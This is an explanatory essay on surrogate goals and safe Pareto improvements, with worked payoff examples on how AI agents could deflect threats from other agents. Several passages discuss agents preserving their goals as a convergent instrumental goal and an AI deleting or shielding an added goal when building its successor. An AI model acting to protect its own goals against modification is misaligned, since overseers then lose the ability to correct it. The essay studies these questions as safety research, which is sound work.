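# Surrogate goals: whether advanced AI would adopt them unaided, and whether learning agents can be trained to use them

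## What a surrogate goal is, and the two questions about learning one

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten to do something harmless. The idea comes from research on conflict between AI systems. As these systems do more work without supervision, they will also interact more, and some may try to coerce others by threatening to hurt them unless they hand something over. Sometimes the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. A surrogate goal does not stop the threat, but it means the victim loses little when this happens.

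*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) gives the standard illustration. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can tell her to pay or die. Her utility function, U, is a numerical measure of how good each outcome is to her. She adds a second term, V, which treats the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as a terrible loss, and from then on she acts to maximise U′ = U + V. If V has enough weight, Bob gets as much leverage from threatening to make the sphere as from threatening to kill her. If he makes the sphere because she refuses to pay, Alice is still alive.

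Alice may still pay, because preventing the sphere now matters enormously to her and Baumann wants her to respond to sphere threats just as she would have responded to death threats. Bob's extortion therefore works about as often as before, and the surrogate goal protects her only when the extortion fails.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which tries to build this behaviour into language models, gives a business example. A business owner lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business unless he leaves the local market. The owner can instruct his agent to treat the competitor burning $100 of her own money as seriously as her spending it on the advertising. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success,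 and if she does burn it, the owner loses nothing.

The owner is the principal, the party whose interests count, and the AI agent is his delegate. His business is the original goal. The advertising threat is the default threat, and the money-burning threat is the surrogate threat. When we say that software "cares" about burnt money, we mean only that it acts in a particular way. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) calls a policy concession-equivalent if, roughly, it makes the agent as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to a default threat that would be about as bad for the threatener to carry out. An agent can follow such a policy without any broad change to its preferences.

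### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 80 to each side. If the target refuses, the threatener spends 100 to carry out the threat and the target suffers harm worth 300. The target refuses 40% of the time.

The target loses 80 if it gives in and 300 if it refuses and the threat is carried out, but it does not know whether the threatener will follow through. Refusing is the better bet if the target puts the chance of that below 80/300, or about 27%. In this example the threatener always follows through, so a target that mistakes the threat for a bluff will refuse and lose 300.

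| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target gives in | +80 | −80 |
| Target refuses a default threat | −100 | −300 |
| Target refuses a surrogate threat | −100 | 0 |
| Average per default threat | +8 | −168 |
| Average per surrogate threat | +8 | −48 |

The threatener's average is 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = 8, so threatening pays, though not by much. The target loses 168 on average, and 120 of that comes from the threats that the threatener carries out. Replace the default threat with a surrogate threat of equal cost, keep the refusal rate at 40%, and those 120 disappear while the threatener still earns 8. (The last column counts the target's original interests only. An agent with the surrogate goal would rank a refused surrogate threat as badly as a loss of 300.)

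Whether a surrogate goal works depends heavily on how often the target refuses surrogate threats. If the target knows that the surrogate is harmless and refuses these threats half the time, each one brings the threatener 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 100 = −10 on average. Default threats still bring 8, so the threatener goes back to making those, and the surrogate achieves nothing.

Even with equal refusal rates, the threatener is only indifferent between the surrogate threat and the default one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) deals with this by making the surrogate threat cost slightly less. If burning the money cost the threatener 95 and the default threat cost 100, the surrogate threat would bring 10 and the default threat 8. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent somewhat less willing to give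 in to default threats. The drawback is that if a threatener overlooks the surrogate, perhaps out of incompetence, this change makes the agent's behaviour worse.

### Why anyone carries out a threat

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard argument that none of this should happen. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. A stricter version, subgame perfect equilibrium, also requires each step to make sense when the player takes it. Once the target has refused, the threatener gains nothing by spending 100 to hurt it, so a rational threatener in a one-off encounter would back down. The target can foresee this, so it refuses and the threat fails.

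Commitment offers a way out of the argument. A player commits by removing one of its own later options or making that option worse for itself. A committed threatener will carry out its threat, and the threat is credible if the target can see the commitment. Reputation can also make threats credible when the parties meet repeatedly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda also points to experiments in which people turn down unfair offers at their own expense, which suggests that systems trained among other agents might pick up similar habits. AI systems may find commitment easier than people do, since they could, for instance, send out a subordinate agent bound to instructions that the other side can audit.

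When threats are credible, the example has two obvious equilibria. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the target is set on refusing and the threatener makes no threat. The threatener prefers the first and the target prefers the second. If each acts on the one it prefers, they reach the outcome both most want to avoid, with 100 spent and 300 of harm done. Surrogate goals are meant to address this outcome, and they don't settle which side should get its way.

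### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems. Baumann's 2017 blog post was the first publication on the idea and coined the term, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. The post won $2,000 in a prize round that closed on 31 December 2017, and the judges called adding failsafes to an AI's utility function "a promising idea" (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano 2018, *Announcement*). The broader idea dates back at least to 1990, when Werner Raub described how players might adapt their own preferences to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

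Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar device to guard against more than extortion. An AI that contains an exact description of human values also implicitly contains a description of the worst possible world, and a single flipped sign could make it try to produce that world. Yudkowsky therefore considered giving the AI the goal U = V + W, where V stands for human values (in Baumann's notation, V is the added term). Under W, the worst possible event is the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper. A malfunctioning AI would then fill the universe with paper bearing that string, and an extortionist would threaten to write it.

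Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail. The AI would notice that the only reason anyone has to write the string is that the AI's own goals mention it, and would delete W when it designed its successor. He suggested that picking an event that would otherwise happen occasionally, and is easy to prevent, might fix this. Baumann answered that the agent could commit itself to leaving the new goal alone, though he admitted that he did not know how to implement this. The dispute matters a good deal for what an AI would do if left to itself, because an AI's reasons for adopting a surrogate goal also seem to be reasons for getting rid of it.

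Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later formalized and generalized the idea as safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, no matter how they would have bargained without the change.

### What has to hold for it to work

Baumann set out four conditions, and the later work mostly struggles with the same ones.

The surrogate must not interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of exactly 42.82 cm are so rare that Alice can ignore them in ordinary life. Burnt money is a less convenient surrogate, since an agent that minds it might try to stop performance artists from burning banknotes. Baumann preferred a goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from honest trade, which he thought quite difficult.

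The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate were "prevent murder", a single death threat would target both goals. Even with an unrelated surrogate, Bob could threaten both death and the sphere to make the largest threat he can. Baumann therefore suggested a surrogate without an upper limit, such as a loss that grows with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere without also threatening death.

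A surrogate goal also works only if Bob believes Alice has it. If he thinks it is a trick, he will threaten her life as before, leaving her no better or worse off than if she had never changed. Convincing him is awkward because once Alice really does mind the sphere, she has good reason to keep quiet about it, since publicity invites sphere threats. She does better to announce the change before making it. Baumann expected the problem to shrink for advanced AI, since a threatener might be able to check its target's goals by running a faithful simulation of it.

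The hardest condition to meet is probably threatener-neutrality, which requires that the change make threats neither more nor less attractive. If burning the money in the example costs the threatener 60, while carrying out the default threat costs 100, the surrogate threat has an expected profit of 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 60 = 24. That is three times the profit from the default threat, so more threateners will make threats. If burning the money costs 130, the expected profit is −4, and the threatener ignores the surrogate and uses the default threat. The target could discourage this by refusing default threats more often, but threateners who lose income as a result have a motive to punish the target, and Baumann pointed out that the punishment would fall on the original goal. Costs also change over time and differ between threateners. Better mining, for example, makes platinum spheres cheaper. Baumann's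 follow-up post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that one side or the other will usually not know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

### Three ways to end up with one

Today's AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, and two kinds matter here. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training then makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. The system's rule for what to do in each situation is its policy. Most such systems are "model-free": they learn what actions are worth from the rewards that follow, without representing why those actions bring reward. A "model-based" system predicts the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities, usually on examples of an input paired with the desired output.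 For example, a developer could make a chatbot terse by fine-tuning it on questions paired with one-word answers.

An agent could reason its way to a surrogate goal. It would recognize that threats against its original goal are damaging and that a harmless substitute would draw those threats instead, then commit itself to the substitute. Baumann hoped that future systems would "figure out the details if they reason correctly about game theory and decision theory".

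Training or selection could also produce the behaviour without anyone intending it, if agents that happened to have it did better. Baumann suggested that humans might do something similar when they react with fury to the burning of a flag or a holy book, which may be a surrogate for concern about the country or religion itself. He called this debatable and said that presumably nobody consciously decided on it.

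Alternatively, a designer can give the agent a surrogate goal. The business owner can write the instruction, or a developer can fine-tune the model until it responds to surrogate threats the same way it responds to default ones. In either case, the agent doesn't need to understand why the surrogate goal is useful.

In 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked how advanced learning agents could "be trained to reason correctly about the choice of surrogate goal", and whether agents able to read each other's source code would adopt such goals automatically in some circumstances. Two questions are central to the subject. The first is whether capable AI systems would develop surrogate goals unaided, either by reasoning or as an unplanned result of their training. The second is whether current learning methods, especially reinforcement learning, can produce the behaviour, whether or not a designer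 intends it.

Evidence on one question is weak evidence on the other. A developer who fine-tunes a model to respond the same way to both kinds of threat learns that the model can be trained to do so, but very little about whether it would have done so unaided. Likewise, a system that can explain the platinum sphere perfectly may still behave quite differently from its explanation when someone threatens to make one.

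The table shows a problem specific to reinforcement learning. If the reward measures the principal's real losses, the agent loses nothing by refusing a surrogate threat and 80 by giving in, so the simplest thing for it to learn is to refuse every surrogate threat. A threatener facing such an agent loses 100 each time it tries one, but earns 8 on average by going back to the threat that does real harm.

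## Reasons a planning agent would give itself a surrogate goal

A planning agent can predict how threateners would treat different versions of itself, then change itself into the version that would lose least by its current standards. It therefore does not have to learn how to respond to threats only from its principal's actual losses.

### The argument from self-interest

The argument has five premises.

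1. The agent expects other agents to threaten its original goal.
2. It will refuse some of these threats, and threateners will carry out at least some of the threats it refuses.
3. Before the threats arrive, it can change its own goals, or the goals of a successor (an agent that it builds or trains to take over its work).
4. Threateners can check that the change is real.
5. Afterwards the agent gives in to surrogate threats as often as it would have given in to default threats.

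If all five conditions hold, and the surrogate threat is slightly easier to carry out, threateners will switch to it and do less damage to the original goal. This works even if the agent isn't kind or peaceful, as long as it cares about its original goal and reasons correctly about other agents.

Threateners also gain a little from surrogate goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which defines concession equivalence, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that whenever the target refuses, the threatener uses fewer resources carrying out a threat against the surrogate goal than against the original. He says it has almost no reason to change what it demands, though it might demand very slightly more, in proportion to the saving. Baumann even thought threateners might explain surrogate goals to their future targets, presumably in return for a surrogate that made threats slightly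 more profitable.

In the example from the previous section, a working surrogate goal cuts the target's average loss per threat by 120, from 168 to 48.

A surrogate goal might also attract more threats. Suppose 20% of the agent's encounters with other agents involve a threat. Without the surrogate goal, it loses 168 per threat, or an average of 0.2 × 168 = 33.6 per encounter. With the surrogate goal, it loses 48 per threat, so it would still lose less on average unless threats rose to 70% of encounters, where the average loss is again 0.7 × 48 = 33.6.

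That margin depends on how often the agent refuses to give in. If g is the chance that it gives in, L its loss from giving in, r the chance that it refuses, and H the harm when the threatener follows through, the number of threats can grow by a factor of 1 + rH/(gL) before the gain is gone. In the example the factor is 3.5. For an agent that refuses only 5% of threats it is about 1.2, so a rise in threats from 20% of encounters to 24% would cancel the benefit. Surrogate goals should therefore appeal most to agents that refuse often, while an agent that nearly always gives in has little reason to adopt one.

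### Situations in which it fails

Each premise can fail separately. The table keeps the same figures and gives the average loss to the original goal.

| Situation | What happens | Loss per threat with the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always gives in | Threateners never have to carry out a threat, so there is no harm to divert | 80, as before |
| The agent cannot change its goals in time | Threateners have only the original goal to aim at | 168, as before |
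| Threateners think the change is a trick | They keep making default threats | 168, as before |
| The agent refuses half of all surrogate threats | Surrogate threats lose money, so threateners return to default threats | 168, as before |

An agent that never meets a threat gains nothing either, and bears whatever the new goal costs it in ordinary life.

An AI system might change its own goals with fairly ordinary tools. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lists fine-tuning a model to have a surrogate goal among the commitment abilities that AI systems might develop. An agent could also hand its later bargaining decisions to a successor that has such a goal. Either step leaves the agent free to decide later what to demand and what to accept.

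If a threatener cannot fully verify that the agent has changed, even a 10% doubt can send it back to the default threat. Suppose it is 90% sure of the change and thinks that otherwise the agent will ignore surrogate threats altogether. It then expects the agent to refuse 46% of the time instead of 40%. If the threatener loses 100 by carrying out a surrogate threat, making one brings it 0.54 × 80 − 0.46 × 100 = −2.8 on average, while the default threat still brings 8.

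DiGiovanni's agenda proposes to remedy this by compensating the threatener for the risk. The target commits to treating a surrogate threat like a default threat that costs more to carry out. On these figures, the threatener would prefer the surrogate threat once it cost less than about 76. However, a threatener with no doubts would earn 17.6 from the same threat, more than twice what a default threat brings, and that may attract threateners who would otherwise have stayed away.

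Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several agents share an original goal. Baumann imagined that Alice has relatives who also want her alive and adopt their own surrogate goals. If each picks a different one, Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. If they all pick the same sphere, relatives who care about different things besides Alice may face threats that would never have concerned them otherwise. Baumann proposed a shared scheme in which similar original goals go with similar surrogates. He doubted that agents could easily agree on one, and thought that some might gain by departing from it, for instance by choosing a rarer surrogate that fewer people threaten.

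### Why agents normally protect their goals

We should generally expect an agent to resist changes to its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it has now. If Alice wants money and wants to stay alive, she will turn down a drug that would make her care only about stamps, because she would then spend her money on stamps. Baumann calls goal preservation a "convergent instrumental goal" because it is useful to nearly any agent with nearly any final goal.

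The stamp drug is a bad choice for Alice because, in that case, her goals affect the world only through her own actions. When Bob can threaten her, her goals also affect his actions, because he looks at them to decide what to threaten. Alice can therefore judge the sphere by her present goals, just as she judged the drug, and find that adopting it is worthwhile. Her own later behaviour will be slightly worse by that standard, but Bob's will be much better. It also helps that the surrogate is added to her existing goals, so she still wants money and her life.

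In the example, threats occur in 20% of encounters, so the surrogate goal prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 120 = 24 per encounter. She benefits from adopting it as long as acting on it sets back her original goal by less than roughly that amount. This is easier to achieve if the surrogate goal concerns platinum spheres than if it concerns burnt money.

Baumann also considered a more ambitious version, in which the agent chooses a surrogate whose violation would be good for its original goal. If each refused surrogate threat brought the target a benefit of 50, its average loss per threat would fall from 48 to 28. But the ordinary reason for goal preservation applies in full again, because an agent that tries to prevent something its original goal favours will work against that goal even when no one is threatening it. Baumann thought the surrogate goal might have to stay dormant until a threat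 arrived, and called this variant "particularly brittle".

### Whether the new goal would last

If Alice makes the change, she will judge her plans by U′, which adds her horror of the sphere to her original goals, U. A finished sphere is a loss of 300 under U′, so her average loss from sphere threats is 168, the same as her average loss from death threats under U. If that loss was a good reason to change her goals once, it looks like a good reason to change them again.

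Yudkowsky expected such an agent to delete the added goal when it designed its successor. Baumann added that it might instead adopt another surrogate goal to protect the sphere.

By the example's figures, Alice is much more tempted to shield the sphere with a third goal than to delete it. If she deletes the sphere from her goals, Bob goes back to death threats. U′ also counts her death as a loss of 300, so her average loss stays at 168. If she adds a third, harmless goal and Bob starts threatening that, her average loss by U′ falls to 48. An agent would gain from deletion if the surrogate attracted more threats than the original goal did, or if the agent considered the surrogate outcome worse than any other. The second condition holds in Yudkowsky's example, where the string of characters on paper is by design the worst thing that can happen. A milder form of it may be common, because DiGiovanni's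 agenda describes a surrogate goal as one that the successor cares about slightly more than the original.

Deleting the surrogate goal would endanger Alice's original goals, since it would restore the threats against her life. Replacing it with another surrogate would do them no direct harm, provided the new goal was as harmless as the sphere. But threateners would have to keep track of the changes. If Bob expects Alice to replace the sphere next week, he has little reason to threaten it, whereas every version of her values her life. After several replacements, Bob could well decide that her life is the only reliable target.

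Baumann's main reply was that Alice could commit to making no further changes. For instance, she could come to value keeping U′ for its own sake, so that dropping the sphere or shielding it would count as a loss. He noted, crediting Johannes Treutlein, that a ban on all changes to her goals might go too far, because she may later discover good reasons to change them that nobody has thought of yet. A narrower commitment would rule out only tampering with the surrogate.

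The dormant surrogate goal may also help here. Until someone makes a threat, Alice still judges everything by U, under which the trigger saves her 120 per threat, so Baumann saw no incentive for her to remove it before then. The instability then arises only after the threat arrives, when she has begun to object to the sphere and must decide whether to pay.

Yudkowsky's own fix is to choose a surrogate event that would sometimes happen anyway. Deleting the goal would not prevent those events, so the agent has a reason to leave the goal in its successor, which can then go on preventing them. But the surrogate is then no longer rare, so preventing it takes some effort, and Yudkowsky noted that the designer would have to balance the weights so that the agent didn't spend all its effort on it. He preferred to avoid the problem altogether by building early AI systems that never contain a complete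 description of human values and so have no record of what people would find worse than death.

An agent could also leave its preferences alone and adopt a policy of making the same concessions it would make if it had the surrogate goal. It would then not care about the sphere, so it would have no reason to shield it, but it would also see no point in making concessions to prevent one.

### Ignoring a surrogate threat once it arrives

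How an agent deals with that depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose actions based on its goals and beliefs. An agent using causal decision theory compares the effects of the actions now available to it. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy (a full plan of what to do in each situation) that would have looked best before it knew which situation it would face.

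Suppose the business owner's AI is a causal agent that cares only about the business. If the competitor threatens to burn her own money, the agent refuses to give in, because giving in would cost 80 and refusing would cost nothing. If the competitor can predict this, she threatens to spend the money on negative advertising instead, and the business loses 168 per threat on average.

An updateless agent compares whole policies. If it ignores money-burning threats, its competitor makes advertising threats, and the agent loses 168 on average. If it treats both kinds of threat alike, she makes money-burning threats, and it loses 48 on average. It picks the second policy and sticks to it, although in 60% of cases this means giving up something worth 80 to stop her from burning her own money, which looks foolish at the time. The agent gives in only because the competitor chose her threat by predicting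 how it would respond. If she chose her threats without predicting its response, an updateless agent would have no reason to give in either.

Baumann thought updatelessness might be a cleaner way to look at the subject. An updateless agent doesn't need to modify itself. If the best policy for U is to act like an agent that maximises U + V when someone threatens the surrogate, the agent acts that way without changing U. Yudkowsky's objection then mostly doesn't apply, since the agent has no added goal to delete.

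A causal agent can get the same result if it acts early enough. Before any threat has arrived, it can compare leaving its successor as it is with giving the successor a surrogate goal. The surrogate goal causes competitors who inspect the successor to make different threats, which saves 120 each time. DiGiovanni's earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the general point that a causal agent can commit in advance to policies that an updateless agent would follow anyway.

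The remaining difference is mostly in preparation. A causal agent has to foresee the threats and have some way to bind itself, whereas an updateless agent can in principle work out the right policy after the threat has arrived. Even this advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the agent must already have been updateless when the threatener made its prediction, before the threat, and the threatener must have had some way of knowing that. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls these "big assumptions", and DiGiovanni's later work treats a resolution to decide updatelessly as one more commitment.

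It's also unclear that AI systems would end up updateless. The same post argues that nothing obviously selects for such decision theories, and notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms favour causal behaviour. The argument from self-interest gives no protection to a causal system that did not prepare.

### Whether refusing threats would make surrogate goals unnecessary

An agent capable of all this planning might do better to refuse every threat. If threateners know that the target never gives in, they expect to lose 100 on each threat, so they make none. The target then loses nothing, whereas with a surrogate goal it would lose 48. Threats become unprofitable even if the target refuses only slightly more than 80 times out of 180, or about 44% of the time, which is the rate at which a threatener in the example breaks even. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game /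 decision theory* discusses a well-known proposal of this type called "Fair Policy", in which the agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only threateners who take it into account, and DiGiovanni, in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), explains why some might not. In his example, Alice and Bob each write a program to bargain for them, which a trusted server holds. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, which would make conflict less likely. But Alice knows that anyone who reads first probably means to adapt to what they find, so she has an incentive to include a clause that demands more from readers. Bob can foresee this, so he may commit without looking, accepting some risk of conflict in return for a better deal if Alice yields. Having his program back down automatically whenever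 the demands clash doesn't help, because Alice can write a clause that demands more from such programs too.

The same reasoning applies to threats. The threatener in the example profits if targets give in more than about 56% of the time. If it thinks 60% of targets give in, it expects to make 8 per threat, even if it knows nothing about the particular target. It could check first and threaten only targets that would give in, but then every target that expected a check would have a reason to always refuse. So it may commit to a threat without checking. If the target always refuses, the threatener spends 100 and does 300 worth of harm.

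A target that refuses threats adopts that policy without waiting to see what the threatener has committed to, because giving way to earlier commitments would invite people to make them. A threatener can use the same reasoning to commit without finding out the target's policy. This weakens the objection that the threatener would have done better to find out first. Updateless decision theory doesn't settle which of them should give way. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, two updateless agents that both decline to be swayed by the other's demands are back in the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each drives on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and their starting expectations may differ.

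DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents are guaranteed to avoid the crash by reasoning alike. Agents with the same decision theory can still model the situation differently or notice different evidence, and then their choices are no longer correlated. He also doubts that experience would solve this problem, because past dealings may have involved much lower stakes and the other agent has probably changed its beliefs since. He therefore objects to assuming that advanced agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, which requires roughly correct beliefs about the other side's strategy. Here each side has a motive to commit before it has those beliefs.

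*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, since aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones. He doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable, or even that risking one is rational. (His bargaining model also leaves out another source of conflict, private information, such as a threatener's uncertainty about how much the target stands to lose.) But even occasional failures of refusal can cause large losses, because a target that refuses every threat loses 300 each time one is made anyway. With threats in 20% of encounters, a surrogate goal that works reduces the average loss to 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 per encounter. Refusing every threat would have to cut threats to about 3% of encounters to match that.

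An agent can both refuse threats and adopt a surrogate goal. Baumann said that a surrogate goal can be combined with any other measure against extortion. A target that always refuses has the most to gain from one, since every threat against it ends in harm. One worry is that a threatener who commits without first learning about its target will also fail to notice the surrogate goal. *Taboo “equilibrium”* partly answers this in a passage about safe Pareto improvements in general. Bob has a reason to avoid learning what Alice will demand, because knowing it might lead him to concede, but it is much less clear why he would expect to lose by learning that she offers a less damaging form of conflict. A threatener could therefore avoid learning how stubborn its target is and still find out which threat is easiest to carry out.

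If an agent both adopts a surrogate goal and refuses to give in to threats, the order may matter. Baumann suggested adopting the surrogate goal first, so that threateners who lose income because of the refusals would also direct any punishment at the surrogate goal.

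## What game theory proves about changing a delegate's goals

In the running example, the benefit of a surrogate goal depends on how often the target refuses, and a principal may have no idea how often its delegate would. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that a principal can sometimes improve its instructions without knowing this.

In their setting, each principal has a delegate that it trusts to play a game better than it could itself. By default, each principal tells its delegate to do as well as it can. The principals can instead limit which actions the delegates may take and change the payoffs they try to maximise. The delegates have no interests of their own and have to follow their instructions, which everyone can read.

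### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. In each cell, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
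| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert with armies, they fight a war and get −3 each. If only one has an army, it invades the other. A country always does better with an army, so both commissions raise one, which leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner. Each commission then wants to demand the desert only if it expects the other to refrain, so even two excellent strategists can guess wrong and start a war.

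The parliaments could agree that both will refrain, for a payoff of 1 each. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands with probability 1/4 and each country averages 0.75, so the deal would help both. But if Aliceland thinks Bobbesia would back down, it expects to get 2 without the deal, so it refuses. Because Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not assign probabilities to what their commissions would do, they look for a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which here means a set of instructions certain to leave no principal worse off than the default instructions would.

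In this game, the SPI is for both parliaments to forbid an army and to tell their commissions to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. The commissions then play this game:

| Aliceland ↓ / Bobbesia → | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, no army | −3, −3 (true payoffs 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions count a clash as −3, so they have the same reasons as before to be bold or cautious, but each country gets 1 from an unarmed clash. If each commission demands with probability 1/4, they clash in one game in 16, and making those clashes unarmed instead of wars raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. A country that is certain its rival would back down loses nothing, because it still gets 2. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other parliament giving a matching one, because an unarmed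 country facing an army gets −5.

### Two assumptions about the delegates

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Oesterheld and Conitzer's elimination assumption is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action would not change how they play the rest of the game.

Their isomorphism assumption concerns games that have no such actions left. Two games are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. That is, we can match up the actions so that for every outcome a and every player i,

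uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ

where Φ(a) is the matching outcome in the other game, λᵢ is a positive number and cᵢ is any constant. The assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games in matching ways.

By the elimination assumption, the commissions play the full Demand Game just as they would play its top left corner. That corner is isomorphic to the game without armies, with λ = 1 and c = 0 for both countries, so we can match the outcomes one by one. If both commissions would have demanded with armies, both now demand without them. If only Aliceland would have demanded, only Aliceland demands now, and the other two outcomes match in the same way. The new game is an improvement because three of the four outcomes are worth the same as before, while a harmless clash worth 1 to each country replaces a war worth −3 to each.

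Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of link between two games an outcome correspondence. They prove that new instructions are an SPI if and only if there is an outcome correspondence that maps every default outcome to one at least as good for all the principals. This nearly restates the definition, but it clarifies that anyone who calls a surrogate goal safe has to defend a claim about how play with the goal would compare with play without it. They don't have to predict how the game would be played in either case.

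Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions fairly weak and describe delegates that would satisfy them. Each delegate deletes the dominated actions, looks up the remaining game in an enormous book of games, and plays the action the book recommends. Isomorphic games share a page, so the delegate plays them the same way.

Real delegates may behave differently. People often settle on an option because its name or setting makes it stand out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Renaming the actions can therefore change how people play. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the game's description could include such context, but their analysis assumes there is none. The elimination assumption is also implausible in most games if delegates can make their own commitments, delegate again or meet repeatedly. For example, cheating strictly dominates cooperating in a one-off Prisoner's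 Dilemma, but two programs that can read each other's code may each cooperate on condition that the other does. This limitation is awkward for AI systems because the ability to commit also makes their threats credible.

### When only one side changes its delegate

Both countries have to change their instructions in the Demand Game, but with a surrogate goal only the target changes its delegate. That makes it a unilateral SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms. In their example, two robots share a resource and choose between two projects. The owners prefer different projects, but both do better if the robots work on the same one. The first robot always gains by stealing from the shared resource, so the second controls access tightly, which makes both less efficient.

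The first owner can commit her robot not to steal, and the second robot can then relax its controls. But the commitment also changes what she gains from each project, so the second owner may worry that the robots will settle on the project he likes less. She therefore changes what her robot maximises, so that it chooses between the projects as it would have without the commitment. The table uses the payoffs in the 2021 draft, with the first owner's payoff first.

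| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Theft and tight control (default) | No theft and free access | What robot 1 maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Both owners now do better, whichever projects the robots would have chosen. The second owner doesn't have to change his robot. His payoffs have all risen by 1, so his robot's choice of project has the same structure as before.

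The business example almost fits this pattern. The competitor can make no threat, threaten advertising or threaten to burn money, and the owner's agent has a rule for answering each threat. Suppose carrying out either threat costs her 100, and the owner commits his agent to swap the values it gives the two threats, so that it counts burnt money as a loss of 300 and advertising as harmless. The new game is the old one with the names of the two threats swapped. By the isomorphism assumption, the competitor threatens to burn money whenever she would have threatened advertising, and the agent gives in just as often. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, the owner loses nothing instead of 300, and she still loses 100.

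However, the swap also works in reverse. If she would have threatened an ordinary agent with burning money, she now threatens advertising. The change is safe only if she would never have threatened to burn money by default. She very plausibly wouldn't have, since an ordinary agent would ignore that threat, but this doesn't follow from the elimination assumption. Threatening to burn money would be her best move against an agent that gave in only to that threat, and following that rule does the agent no harm if she never makes the threat.

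Baumann's Alice adds a fear of the sphere without giving up her fear of death. This makes her safer against a threatener who doesn't notice the change. But it gives Bob two equally good threats, and the two assumptions don't determine which he will choose.

### How hard it is to find an improvement

Deciding whether a game has an SPI that follows from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players and only one of them changing its delegate. Roughly, this means a computer can check a proposed SPI quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every game. The hard part is matching up actions. After deleting the dominated ones, we have to find a copy of the remaining game within the full game, with payoffs at least as good for everyone.

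If the full game has m actions in total and l of them survive deletion, the search takes on the order of mˡ steps. For the Demand Game that is 8⁴, or 4,096. For a game with 200 actions of which 20 survive, it is about 10⁴⁶.

The problem becomes much easier if the principals can attach any feasible outcome to their delegates' choices. For example, the commissions could play the Demand Game on paper, as a "token game", with an agreement that if both demand the desert, both countries will in fact refrain. An SPI of this kind exists whenever some feasible outcome is better for everyone than one the delegates might reach. A computer can check this quickly if it knows which outcomes the delegates might reach.

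Accepting only SPIs can mean giving up large average gains. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the delegates might reach payoffs of (4, 0) half the time and (0, 4) the other half, for an average of 2 each. The principals could instead instruct them to take an outcome worth 3 to each. This raises both averages, but whichever principal would have received 4 loses 1, so it isn't an SPI. No SPI in this game gives both principals an average of 3.

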